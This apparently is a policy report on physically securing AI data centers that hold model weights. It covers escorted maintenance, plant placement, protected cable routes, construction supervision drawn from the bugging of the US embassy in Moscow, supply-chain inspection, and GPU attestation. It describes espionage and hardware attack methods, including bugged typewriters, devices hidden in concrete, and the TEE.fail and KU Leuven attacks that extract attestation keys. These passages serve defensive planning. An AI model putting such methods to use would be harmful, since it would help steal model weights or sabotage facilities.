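If the pump is in the data hall, the technician has to leave any phone or other wireless device outside. Guards inspect the tools and the new pump, whose controller is another computer entering the Red Zone. A pump weighing several hundred kilograms won't fit through a one-person vestibule, so staff have to open the loading entrance. They turn on a warning light, which the Department of Defense accepts for telling occupants that an uncleared person is inside. Two people from the highest sensitivity level have to be there throughout. For maintenance on telecommunications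 equipment in SCIFs, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants escorts with technical knowledge. A data hall needs them too, because an escort who knows nothing about pumps can't tell a repair from sabotage.

If a hall's machinery needed 20 four-hour visits a week, with two escorts per visit, escorting would take 160 hours a week, the full working time of four of the company's most thoroughly vetted people.

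Access is harder to control in an emergency. If a pump stopped and no spare took over, heat from the racks could stay in the water around them. At 65 megawatts, 100 cubic meters of water would warm by 10°C in about a minute. Staff facing the loss of a hall full of chips would be tempted to let a technician in without the usual checks, and a spy who knew this could cause the fault on purpose. Even the SCIF rules require staff to escort emergency crews only as far as is practical.

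The Department of Defense wants utilities and general support spaces outside secure areas. For a data hall, an owner can put pumps, power equipment and their controls in a gallery along the hall's outer wall, with its own doors and alarms. The gallery then adds another security layer around the Red Zone. Some machinery will probably stay inside the hall, such as the units that transfer heat from the racks' coolant to the building's water, but machinery with fewer moving parts needs fewer maintenance visits.

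With the machinery moved out, a Black Zone mechanic can't touch the racks but can still shut off their cooling, and the gallery's pipes and cables are good places to plant a sensor. If the owner worries about sabotage as well as theft, the gallery also needs vetted mechanics and cameras, though not every Red Zone control.

If the pumps are already in the hall, the owner has to find space for a plant room outside, cut new openings in the perimeter and reroute the main pipes while the racks are without cooling. An owner with no spare space beside the hall may have to keep paying for escorts.

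### Shared power, cooling and fire suppression

Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how well separate Red Zones must be isolated from one another when they share power, cooling or fire suppression, each of which poses a different problem.

When zones share a power supply, a fault in one can shut down another, and equipment on the same circuit may pick up signals from the protected machines. The Department of Defense asks for a separate feeder for sensitive equipment, with control over how its power is distributed. When zones share cooling, a mechanic working for one can stop the pumps of another. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-171-05*, which includes criteria for SCIFs in training centers, calls for separating a SCIF's heating and cooling equipment from the rest of the building's.

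Fire suppression systems can cause damage. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the structures, cut off power and set off the fire suppression systems, and the water caused further damage. If two zones share such a system, a fire or false alarm in one could drench the other. Fire alarms may also unlock doors so that people can escape, so an intruder could use a false alarm to get in.

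Full separation would mean buying separate pumps, transformers and sprinkler controls for each zone and making floor space for them. A company could reasonably accept some sharing between two Red Zones with the same staff and security, but not between a Red Zone and another tenant. Until the draft specifies whether zones may share this equipment, a designer can leave room for a second set and put valves and switches where the two systems could later be divided.

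### Cable routes between buildings

A spy may try to tap a cable that carries data from one Red Zone to another. Thiergart and colleagues require all traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone to use a protected distribution system, a cable route with physical defenses built to a US government instruction, CNSS's *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015). One type is a steel pipe with welded or glued joints, encased in concrete where it runs underground. Another has an alarm that sounds if somebody disturbs it. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a military security checklist, recommends the alarmed type wherever people cannot see the cable, such as above a ceiling or under a floor. Staff then test the alarm at least weekly instead of inspecting the route every day.

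The government requires protected routes for unencrypted data, but the Department of Defense advises designers to avoid them if they can because the routes have to be inspected. It suggests placing the encryption equipment inside the secure area or right beside it, so that only encrypted data leaves. Thiergart and colleagues want protected routes even for encrypted links between buildings, so that an attacker would have to defeat both the route's protection and the encryption.

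The land limits where such a route can go. The *Protected Distribution System Checklist* (2016) from DCSA, the agency that oversees security at US defense contractors, requires a cable hung between buildings to be at least five meters up, in a lit area and easy to inspect. The cable may cross only property that the government or the contractor owns or leases, so if a public road divides the campus, the owner would need another solution. Links between distant cities cannot follow a protected route the whole way, and for these the draft relies on two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers.

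An owner can add a route across its own land later, but trenching between two finished buildings means working around buried power lines, water mains and fiber. Laying empty concrete-encased pipes while the ground is open avoids this. Few pipes are needed because the draft also limits how much data may leave a Weight Enclave.

### Which measures can wait

| Measure | Adding it to a running site | Main obstacle |
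|---|---|---|
| Guards and patrols | Easy | Hiring and vetting |
| Cameras and sensors outside the hall | Easy | Few |
| Fence and gates | Usually possible | Space between the building and the property line |
| Vestibules | Possible, one entrance at a time | Floor space at each door |
| Protected cable routes | Possible on the owner's land | Digging among buried services |
| Separate power and cooling for each zone | Difficult | Space for duplicate equipment, and shutdowns |
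| Plant outside the Red Zone | Difficult | Rerouting main pipes and feeders |
| Larger plot | Only if a neighbor sells | Other people's property |
| Different neighbors | Rarely possible | Other people's property |
| Sole use of a shared building | Only if the other tenants leave | Their leases |

The items in the lower half of the table are the reason for the first rule in the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in July 2026. Under this rule, security staff help choose the site before anyone buys land or signs a lease. They should consider threats, present and future neighbors, the legal jurisdiction, and whether the site can meet the required standards without excessive spending to compensate for its weaknesses. The association represents companies that sell security equipment and services, which have an interest in being consulted early, but this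 advice would often lead a client to buy less equipment because a well-chosen site needs fewer compensating measures.

The rule is general and sets no weight for security relative to power and permits, which usually decide where a data center goes. The association plans more detailed guidance. A security officer who joins at this stage may be unable to veto the only site with a grid connection but can still influence where the hall stands on the plot and how far it is from the road.

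A company that leases space can also negotiate security rights in the contract, such as a veto over new tenants, control of the rooms above and below the hall, and permission to search the parking lot and shared plant rooms. A landlord with an empty building may agree to these terms before signing the lease but has little reason to do so afterward.

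## Who builds the facility and how the work is supervised

To build a data center, a company has to let hundreds or thousands of workers it doesn't know onto the site. They pour the floor, close the walls and lay the cables, and any of them could leave behind something that no later search would find. For this reason, the US government controls who builds its own secure rooms and watches them work. Its worst failure to do so was at its embassy in Moscow, where Soviet workers filled the structure with listening devices.

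### Why a later search is not enough

Ordinary building materials interfere with most of the tools used to search a building for hidden devices. Metal detectors respond to the steel in reinforced concrete. X-rays are slow and usually need access to both sides of a wall. A nonlinear junction detector sends out a radio signal and picks up the distorted echo that electronic parts return, even when they have no power. In Moscow, Soviet workers mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). A loose diode costs almost nothing and can set off the same alarm as a real device, so searchers have to dig it out to be sure.

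Some devices are even harder to detect. For years a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States, a gift from the Soviets, hung in the US ambassador's Moscow residence with a tiny microphone inside. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Hyde (1990) quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who recalled that standard detection equipment found nothing. The device worked only when somebody beamed radio energy at it from outside.

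A current sensor beside a power feed would be more useful to a spy in a data hall than a microphone, since it could pick up the kind of signal that researchers have used to tell AI training from other work. The spy would probably not use a microphone because the hall is too loud.

### The security plan and the people who enforce it

The construction security plan has to be ready before the owner awards the contract, so that bidders can include its rules in their prices. A contractor who learns of the rules after winning the bid will ask for more money and time. Brown and colleagues list the plan's headings, which include adjacent spaces, control of the drawings, the workers, site security, and how the builder buys, ships and stores materials.

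Inside the United States, the rules on workers are fairly light. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that US companies using US citizens should do the work, but it accepts permanent residents and some other protected groups, such as refugees. If other foreigners take part, the accrediting official must ensure that the plan includes measures to offset the risk. The Center lists identity checks, random searches, barriers and vehicle inspections as options.

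Abroad, the Center requires guards and badges at every site. Two kinds of specialist do most of the supervising:

- Cleared American guards control the gates. They screen every uncleared worker, vehicle and piece of equipment, and they inspect parts of the site at random.
- Construction surveillance technicians watch the work itself. They hold Top Secret clearances and have training in both surveillance and the building trades, so that they can recognize, for example, a steel bar that doesn't belong in a wall.

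An owner building abroad does not need technicians to watch the workers if every worker already has a Top Secret clearance, so the government treats watching workers as a partial substitute for vetting them. This matters to AI companies because they cannot grant clearances but can hire people to watch workers.

Uncleared workers may still install the main pipes and power lines of a new facility abroad while technicians observe. The Center wants an observer present where these lines cross the perimeter and whenever a crew fills in a trench, because the line is hidden after that.

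The site security manager also keeps a list of everyone who worked on the project in the facility's permanent file. If a worker leaves under unusual circumstances, the manager reports it and the accrediting official looks for signs of espionage. The list takes little work to keep and could be valuable later. If the FBI identifies a plasterer as a foreign agent ten years later, the owner can check whether that person worked in the building.

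### How the rules tighten with the threat

The State Department rates how likely each country's spies are to use technical means such as hidden devices. The Center combines this rating with the building's vulnerability. The rules below apply to new SCIFs on foreign sites outside an ambassador's authority.

| | Low or medium threat | High threat, less vulnerable building | High or critical threat, more vulnerable building |
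|---|---|---|---|
| Who may close up, plaster and paint the walls | Americans with Secret clearance | Americans with Top Secret clearance | Americans with Top Secret clearance |
| When technicians start watching uncleared workers | At the start of work on the SCIF or its main utilities | Earlier, if work on adjoining public or office areas starts first | Earlier, if work on adjoining public or office areas starts first |
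| Share of general building materials that buyers may pick at random without inspecting each piece | Up to 35% | Up to 25% | Up to 25% |
| Search for hidden devices at the end | If the accrediting official asks | If the accrediting official asks | Always |

At every threat level, the Center is stricter about finishing work than about general construction, and it can require painters to hold a Top Secret clearance. The finishing crew is the last to see inside the wall, and a painter can hide a patch under the paint that is meant to reveal a break-in.

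The Center bans workers from countries with a critical technical threat. On military bases, the accrediting official may let foreign firms do the general construction, but the site security manager then has to plan for the added risk.

### Building materials

For sites abroad, the Center lets staff buy materials fairly freely as long as they inspect them before use. Materials that staff can't inspect have to come by a secure route from the United States, a secure logistics center or a low-threat country.

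Such a shipment travels either with an approved courier who stays with it around the clock or in a container that shows whether somebody has opened it. If the courier loses sight of the goods, builders cannot use them in the SCIF. On arrival, the goods go into a locked storeroom with slab-to-slab walls or an alarmed shipping container, under the control of cleared Americans.

Buyers may also choose materials at random from local shops, without warning the seller or saying what the materials are for. If a spy plants one doctored panel among 1,000 in a warehouse and a buyer takes 100 at random, there is a 10% chance that the buyer takes the doctored one. For a 95% chance that the buyer takes at least one, the spy has to doctor nearly 30 panels, and can't choose where any of them will end up. The Center warns against returning to the same suppliers, because a pattern would let a spy predict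 the next purchase.

The Center does not apply these purchasing rules inside the United States, so the owner of an AI data center there would have to adopt them voluntarily. The electronic equipment raises further problems, because a chip is harder to check than a sheet of plywood.

### The US embassy in Moscow

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies in each other's capitals. A second agreement, signed on December 4, 1972, set the terms of construction. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would build the foundations and structure and supply the materials for them. For everything else, the owner would choose the materials and supervise the host country's workers, except that it would finish the interiors of the top four floors alone.

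The State Department gave three reasons for accepting Soviet labor. Using American workers in Moscow would have entitled the Soviets to bring their own to Washington, Soviet workers might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow. Arthur Hartman, ambassador from 1981 to 1987, recalled in an interview for ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, that one American negotiator had objected to letting the Soviets make parts of the building off site. By Hartman's account, Henry Kissinger ordered the agreement signed anyway because the Soviet leader was about to visit.

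American officials expected the building to contain listening devices. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* quotes a State Department official named Lamb as saying, "We had a strategy for finding it." The officials also counted on building secure rooms within the Soviet structure.

Construction of the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared how the United States and the Soviet Union supervised the builders of their embassies.

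| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and workers | About 30 Soviets for 100 Americans | 20 to 30 Navy construction personnel for 600 to 800 Soviets |
| Concrete | All poured on site | Cast elsewhere by Soviets, with no American present |
| Materials | All inspected, with work stopped if there was doubt | Looser inspection, with speed first |
| Drawings | Rooms marked only as office areas | Nearly every office named |
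| Cameras | Many, inside and outside | Soon out of action after "mishaps" |
| Identity badges | Strictly enforced | No effective system |

The Soviet precautions did not keep every device out. Hartman said that Americans hid microphones in the Soviet embassy's bricks, and that the Soviets later displayed them all at a press conference. Close supervision and inspection gave the Soviets a building they could search successfully, which the Americans in Moscow never had.

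The United States had several warnings. In 1980, about six months after work on the foundation began, a KGB defector named Victor Sheymov said that the Soviets would put devices in the precast concrete and steel beams, tunnel to the foundation, and later add more devices in the furniture. American investigators confirmed part of this in 1982. Construction continued until August 17, 1985, when the American project director told the Soviet contractor to stop. The building was then about 65% complete.

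Searchers then worked around the clock, often in the cold and dark. They found devices where steel beams met, reinforcing bars altered to work as transmitters, and a power source shaped like a bow tie inside a wall. *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years*, a 1987 press report, describes bars that the Soviets had wired together into one giant antenna. The searchers never fully understood the system. A few suspicious objects turned out to be old cigarette packets in the cement. Eventually engineers worried that further digging would weaken the building.

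### Costing the way out

In 1987 a Senate committee recommended that the government demolish the new U.S. embassy building in Moscow, on which the government had spent $23 million. President Reagan agreed the next year, but Congress was still arguing over the cost in October 1990. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) set out the choices.

| Option | Estimate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | The lower floors would still contain devices |
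| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | The lower floors would still contain devices |
| Demolish to the foundation and rebuild | $270 million | Cost, and possible devices in the foundation |
| Finish the old building for ordinary use and add a secure one | $320–350 million | Years of talks over more land |

Hyde called these figures unreliable because nobody had done detailed studies. In December 1990, GAO, the congressional auditor, estimated in its fact sheet *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* that three alternatives to full demolition would cost $222 million to $336 million. It also found that delay and inflation had already added about $13 million to the $270 million plan. Most of that plan's cost was for security-related items.

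Hyde preferred to demolish the building. He argued that even unclassified talk helps spies choose whom to recruit, and that staff can't help hinting at secrets in the corridors. He conceded that even a complete rebuild could not guarantee that the building would be free of devices.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador the plans of the listening system in the new US embassy building in Moscow. The Americans did not trust the plans to be complete. The Soviet Union dissolved that month, and in June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans finish the building with American materials. In 1994 Congress approved a partial rebuild, the cheaper option, at $240 million. A contractor with Top Secret clearance took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse.

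The Seattle Times' *Behind The Veil, New U.S. Embassy Rises In Moscow* (1997) describes a site wrapped in white sheeting, with about 300 security-cleared workers, not all of them American, who had their own cafeteria, barber and medical clinic. Materials came through Finland under armed guard. The State Department put sensitive work on the new upper floors and public business below, and allowed staff to move in on May 5, 2000. The new embassy cost more than $370 million.

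### How far the Moscow case carries over

The case shows that a determined builder can make a structure that its owner cannot clean, even with years of access and the help of the best technical agencies. Waiting was also expensive, as the rebuild cost about ten times what the government had spent on the office building by the time work stopped, although these sums are not adjusted for inflation.

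It was an extreme case, though, because a hostile state controlled the factories, the workers and the land, and American negotiators had agreed to this in writing. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to plant a device in a data center in Texas would have to recruit or place a few workers among thousands, with no control over where they were assigned. The Soviet methods would need far more cooperation than that, but a smaller device would not, such as a sensor behind one panel beside a power feed.

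Public evidence suggests the partial rebuild worked. The State Department certified the building's security and has used it since, so a suspect structure is not always a total loss. But this approach depended on the building's height, because the new floors could stand on top of the old ones. The owner of a single-story data hall on a concrete slab would instead have to build a clean enclosure inside the old walls or put up another building next door.

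### A current AI campus

The developer Crusoe is building a campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate program, with eight buildings and about four million square feet of floor space. Work began in June 2024, and by January 2025 Crusoe had just over 1,000 construction workers on site, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Later that year, 7,000 people worked there each day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. That is more than 20 times the workforce of the Moscow rebuild.

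Most of the workers on site are employed by contractors. One electrical firm, Rosendin, had about 1,800 workers there at its peak, according to Associated Construction Publications. Sean Goldhammer of the Workers Defense Project, a labor group, told TIME (2026) that having a large network of contractors and subcontractors under time pressure often leads to safety violations at such sites. Goldhammer had not visited a Stargate site and was talking about injuries, but the same conditions make security rules hard to enforce. TIME also cites a 2004 estimate that employers' official logs miss between 33% and 69% of work injuries and illnesses. Subcontractors have similar reasons not to report a missing badge or an unlocked storeroom.

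Work at Abilene is also fast. Each data hall takes about ten months from start to power, and crews work in several halls at once. Workers made the outer wall panels off site, 672 for each of the first two buildings, and installers put up 15 to 20 a day, according to ENR's *Digging Deeper*. The precast concrete in Moscow was also made off site, but at Abilene the contractor's own crews made the panels, so an owner could easily post an inspector in the workshop.

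### Which controls would fit

Abilene would need 2,100 supervisors to match the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, 30 for every 100 workers, and 175 to 350 to match the ratio the Americans used in Moscow. The American ratio failed.

If the 7,000 workers were split evenly among the six buildings of the second phase, each building would have about 1,170 workers and need 350 supervisors at the Soviet ratio. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, the supervisors would cost about $53 million a year. A 100-megawatt building costs about $1.5 billion at the Goldman Sachs figure of $15 million per megawatt, so a year of strict supervision would add about 3.5% to the cost of the building. Supervising only the data halls would cost less.

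If the owner has already bought the accelerators for a 25-megawatt hall, the accelerators lose about $7 million in value for each month the hall is delayed. A two-month delay to all four halls in a building would therefore cost more than a year of supervision.

The shortage of workers is a bigger obstacle than money. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) describes a tight labor market, which citizenship or clearance rules would tighten further. US law also generally forbids employers to hire only citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Private owners without such a requirement would have to rely on background checks and supervision.

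Training programs might help with vetting, because a company that trains its own electricians knows who they are months before they reach a site and has time to check their backgrounds. Meta is spending $115 million on an academy that offers free training in the construction trades, credentials and a guaranteed job, according to *Meta earmarks $115M for workforce academy to support data center construction* (Loria, 2026).

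The SL5 Task Force is developing two ways to vet people with unescorted access to a Weight Enclave. One is a partnership that relies on government investigations. The other uses the draft standard's own sensitivity levels and repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. That schedule suits staff who stay for years, but an electrician on a ten-month job would leave before the first repeat, so the initial check and supervision are the only safeguards for builders.

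Nuclear power provides a civilian precedent. *Security during the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Branch and Baker, 2009) summarized expert advice for the US nuclear regulator on controlling who may enter a plant under construction and checking that they are fit for duty. An AI company could borrow from these controls without requiring security clearances for everyone.

The estimates below are rough. They assume that the 7,000 workers arrive over two hours each morning and that a search takes three minutes.

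| Control | What it would take at Abilene's scale | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Badges and a permanent list of workers | About five turnstiles at five seconds a person | Almost none |
| Random searches of one worker in 20 | Nine searchers each morning | Almost none |
| Searches of everyone | 175 searchers each morning | Queues every day |
| Drawings without room names | A decision during design | None |
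| Photographs of steel and pipes before each floor pour | About 2,500 pictures per hall | Hours per pour |
| Inspection of wall panels at half an hour each | One team per building | Little, if it starts before installation |
| Supervision at the Soviet ratio | 2,100 trained people | Months to recruit, then little |
| Clearance for every worker | 7,000 investigations and a government sponsor | Probably longer than the job itself |

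The photographs are probably the best value on the list. They let an inspector compare the steel with the drawings before the concrete covers it, and they create a record that nobody can make afterward. They do not prevent tampering by themselves, so somebody has to guard the area from the last photograph until the pour to keep a worker from adding a device.

An owner can also reduce the work that needs close supervision by dividing the job, much as the government does abroad. Ordinary crews would build the shell under light supervision. A vetted crew would take over when the first panel of the shield's floor is laid, and from then on anyone else working in the hall would be watched. A device in the slab would then be outside the shield and receive only a faint radio signal. It could still pick up vibration, and a device near an unfiltered power cable could still measure the current. A vetted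 crew of about 300 people, the size of the one in Moscow, could move from hall to hall as ordinary crews finished each shell.

This plan works only if the shield and the walls around it are built as a separate stage in the schedule. At Abilene's pace, crews work in several halls at once, and electricians follow closely behind the people enclosing the building. The owner would have to keep other crews out of each hall until the vetted crew had finished, and write that pause into the contracts before the first crew arrives.

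## Where the hardware comes from

In 1984 the NSA found Soviet bugs in typewriters at the old US embassy in Moscow, where diplomats still worked while the new building went up. The spies who planted them probably never entered the embassy. Hyde blamed an unsecured shipment of typewriters. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), an NSA history of the case, concludes that Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs officials held the machines. A skilled technician could have fitted one in half an hour.

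Each bug sat inside a metal bar that looked solid. It sensed the movements of the arms that turned the typewriter's ball of letters and sent this data in short radio bursts to a listening post, where the Soviets could work out most of the text. The bursts were hard to pick out because they used the same frequencies as local television stations. The Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control when inspectors came, and had designed them not to set off nonlinear junction detectors.

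In 1978 an American technician X-rayed embassy typewriters, but only around the motor and switch, where a bug would have drawn its power. The early bugs ran on batteries instead. In 1983 a friendly government told the NSA about a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The next year the NSA replaced most of the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and took the old machines home to examine. A technician working alone one evening noticed an extra coil on a power switch, X-rayed the whole typewriter and found a bug. He later credited luck for the find. Six of the first 44 typewriters had a bug, and searchers eventually found 16 bugged typewriters at the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The oldest had been shipped in 1976.

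The FBI tried to find out when each machine had arrived and who had typed on it, but failed because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years.

### From the factory to the rack

An accelerator server starts as a chip design. At tapeout, the designers send the finished layout to the factory, and after that nobody can add a circuit to that version of the chip. The factory makes the chips, and other plants mount them on circuit boards, add memory and power supplies, and assemble the boards into trays and racks. The racks then pass through warehouses and customs to the site. For as long as the server runs, it receives spare parts and updates to its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware.

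A battery system, which powers a data hall during an outage and can smooth its demand, takes a similar route. It consists of thousands of cells, a control unit that monitors them, and inverters that turn the cells' direct current into the alternating current the building uses. The maker's technician often sets it up on site, and the maker may keep a remote connection to diagnose faults.

| Stage | What a spy could alter in the server | What a spy could alter in the battery system |
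|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip's circuits | The inverter's software |
| Parts | A chip on a circuit board | A control board, by adding a hidden modem |
| Assembly | Firmware, or an extra component on a board | Firmware, or an extra component on a board |
| Shipping | A power supply or memory module | The control unit |
| Installation | A cable, or a whole tray | Safety limits and passwords |
| Operation | Updates and spare parts | Updates and the remote connection |

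The most tempting target in the server is probably the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that it has its own memory and network connection. Anyone who logs in to it can switch the server on and off, update the server's firmware and use the server as if sitting at its keyboard. NVIDIA's Hopper (2022) and Blackwell (2024) chips have a secure mode that blocks the controller's access to users' data, but the rest of the server has to be protected separately. The Foundation for American Innovation lists these controllers among the gaps in existing data center standards.

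The US government's guidance is still incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the standards agency NIST, covers threats to management controllers and startup firmware but leaves the supply chain, the building, and the power and cooling controls to a separate effort.

### What comes from China

IAPS considers hardware from China especially risky but warns that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. The Moscow typewriters were American IBM machines, so the country of manufacture alone does not determine whether hardware is secure.

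The United States now imports most of its finished AI servers. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for domestic manufacturing, describes chip production in Taiwan and server assembly in Mexico, Vietnam and Thailand. The parts inside are harder to trace. The trade publication I-Connect007 says that the circuit boards in a server with an American flag on it were probably made in China or elsewhere in Asia. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that a surge in Chinese production could make the world heavily dependent on China for foundational chips, the simple ones that most electronic devices need, and that such dependence can take years to undo.

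Power equipment is a bigger problem. US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 by October 2025, according to Techstrong.it, a technology news site. China made 99% of the world's lithium iron phosphate cells, a common type for large battery systems, in 2024, according to International Energy Agency data cited by Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. The site also reports that experts expect the United States to need at least five years to make nearly enough of its own.

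These figures measure dependence and are not evidence of tampering. Much of the concern is about shortages. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), for example, examines how weak points in the supply of electrical equipment could limit the power available for AI by 2030.

Shortages make it harder to be selective about suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), citing Bloomberg, names the supply of transformers, switchgear and batteries as a major reason for the delays. Ground News' *Report Finds US AI Data Centers Rely on Chinese Power Gear* reports waits of up to five years for transformers and says Chinese suppliers charge 20–30% less than competitors. Techstrong.it estimates that this equipment accounts for less than 10% of a data center's cost, so buying all of it elsewhere would add at most about 4% to the total.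 Most developers could afford the increase, but few would accept a delay of several years.

The US government has begun to restrict some of the equipment. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve many electronic devices before sale, stopped approving new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots, according to Li (2026), *US blocks new foreign-made robots and power inverters in AI security crackdown*. Huang (2026), *US FCC curbs Chinese inverters and robots*, in the same Taiwanese trade publication, describes the measure as a restriction on Chinese products, but Li's account covers all foreign ones. Older models presumably remain on sale, since the ban concerns new approvals.

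IAPS proposed a broader approach, in which the Commerce Department would map which data center components come from China. The department would then discourage companies from buying them, through a rule on foreign information technology and the export licenses that companies need to build AI data centers abroad.

### Supplier lists, X-rays and seals

For most of their hardware supply chain controls, Thiergart and colleagues refer companies to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk. A company that follows it keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each one provides, which system uses the product and how critical that system is.

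The owner may buy a battery system from an American firm and never learn who made the inverter's control board, so a list of direct suppliers is not enough. The SL5 draft therefore calls for an inventory of all suppliers, and for contracts that pass the security requirements on to subcontractors. Those requirements will be hard to enforce against a firm three or four contracts away. The owner also has to keep the records for as long as the equipment runs, which for a transformer means decades.

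Lists of approved manufacturers mainly keep out counterfeits. The government also has a Trusted Foundry program of vetted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only if they are working on a government contract.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. Inspectors need a reference to compare the hardware with. The NSA compared its X-rays with images of known-good machines, but often found that the embassy's original diagrams did not match the delivered equipment. A server maker that changes capacitor suppliers halfway through a production run creates the same problem. X-rays can show an extra part on a circuit board, but not a few altered transistors among the billions in a chip.

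Tamper evidence protects equipment that has already passed inspection. Before the NSA shipped the replacement machines to Moscow, its staff tested, X-rayed and dismantled each one and recorded any oddities. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy. The staples in the burlap around the crates had microscopic marks. Light sensors in the trailers recorded every time a door opened, couriers traveled with the cargo, and alarms protected the embassy attic where the machines were kept overnight. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the equipment.

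That shipment weighed about ten tons. The 300 racks in the data hall from earlier examples weigh more than 300 tons, but most of these measures would still work at that scale because they apply to crates and trucks.

### Finding one altered tray in 5,400

Large buyers often inspect a sample of a delivery. If four accelerators share a tray, the hall's 21,600 accelerators arrive on 5,400 trays. When the buyer inspects *n* trays out of *N*, and a spy has altered *k* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered tray is approximately:

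1 − (1 − n ÷ N)^k

If the spy altered one tray and the buyer inspects 200, the chance is 200 ÷ 5,400, or 3.7%.

| Altered trays | Chance that a sample of 200 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 5,130 |
| 10 | 31% | About 1,400 |
| 100 | 98% | About 160 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a change that a factory made to a whole batch, but it is likely to miss a spy's tampering with a single crate in a warehouse. The table's figures also depend on inspectors recognizing every altered tray they examine. If they miss half, the 3.7% falls to under 2%.

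Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features work and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. A design flaw would affect every unit, so a small sample should reveal it.

To catch a single altered tray, the buyer would have to inspect nearly all of them. At an hour per tray, that would take 34 people about four weeks. If no tray could be used until all had passed, the accelerators would lose about $17 million in value during the inspection, or roughly 1% of their cost including servers. An owner protecting the most valuable weights could reasonably accept that loss, and could shorten the delay by inspecting and sealing the trays at the assembly plant.

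Random selection, which the government uses for building materials, also works for racks. If the owner has 300 identical racks and picks one at random for the most sensitive work, a single altered tray has a one in 300 chance of being in that rack. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the supplier doesn't know which rack will go where.

The shielding described earlier gives some protection against devices the inspectors miss. The typewriter bugs transmitted at 30 to 90 MHz, well within the range that a 100 dB enclosure blocks. A device inside such an enclosure would have to send data out another way, such as through the power line or the data network, which the owner can filter or limit.

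### Signed firmware and attestation

Some checks happen inside the chip. A manufacturer signs its firmware with a secret key, and the chip refuses to run any firmware without a valid signature. Attestation goes further by letting a chip prove to somebody else which firmware it is running. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the process for current GPUs:

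1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the chip, where no software can read it.
2. At startup, the chip checks the signature on its firmware and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs a report of these records, and the server's main processor (CPU) adds a report on its own state.
4. A verification service compares both reports with a list of known-good values.
5. If they match, the owner releases the key that decrypts the model.

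These protections slow chips only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a large language model on Blackwell chips with the protections on, output fell by 1% to 7.5%. The test did not cover training.

NVIDIA runs its verification service remotely, but an SL5 Network has no outside connections, so a company would have to do the comparison on site. The check also usually happens once, at startup, but Thiergart and colleagues want it repeated continuously, with a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

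Attestation covers firmware and settings. It would not detect a current sensor hidden in a power supply, or a chip altered before NVIDIA recorded the known-good values. It also depends on the signing keys remaining secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They soldered a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory module. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the device records encrypted data on its way to memory and builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals. SecurityWeek reports that this method can extract attestation keys and undermine the protections on NVIDIA's GPUs. With a stolen key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the model's owner would then send it the key to the model.

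Another team, at KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated similar protections with a module costing less than €50 and brief access to the server's motherboard. Anyone who handles servers between the factory and the data hall could have that access, so attestation works best on equipment the owner has also guarded in transit.

### Gaps in current accelerators

The SL5 draft requires accelerators to protect a model even if a spy controls the server around them or physically attacks the chip. Thiergart and colleagues found that the accelerators on sale in early 2026, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, did not meet this requirement. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, is now in production, according to TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

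Encryption between chips has improved the most. Hopper GPUs exchanged data unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts the links among up to eight GPUs, far fewer than a large training run uses. Vera Rubin encrypts every link in a 72-GPU rack, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). NVIDIA offers encryption between racks through its networking software.

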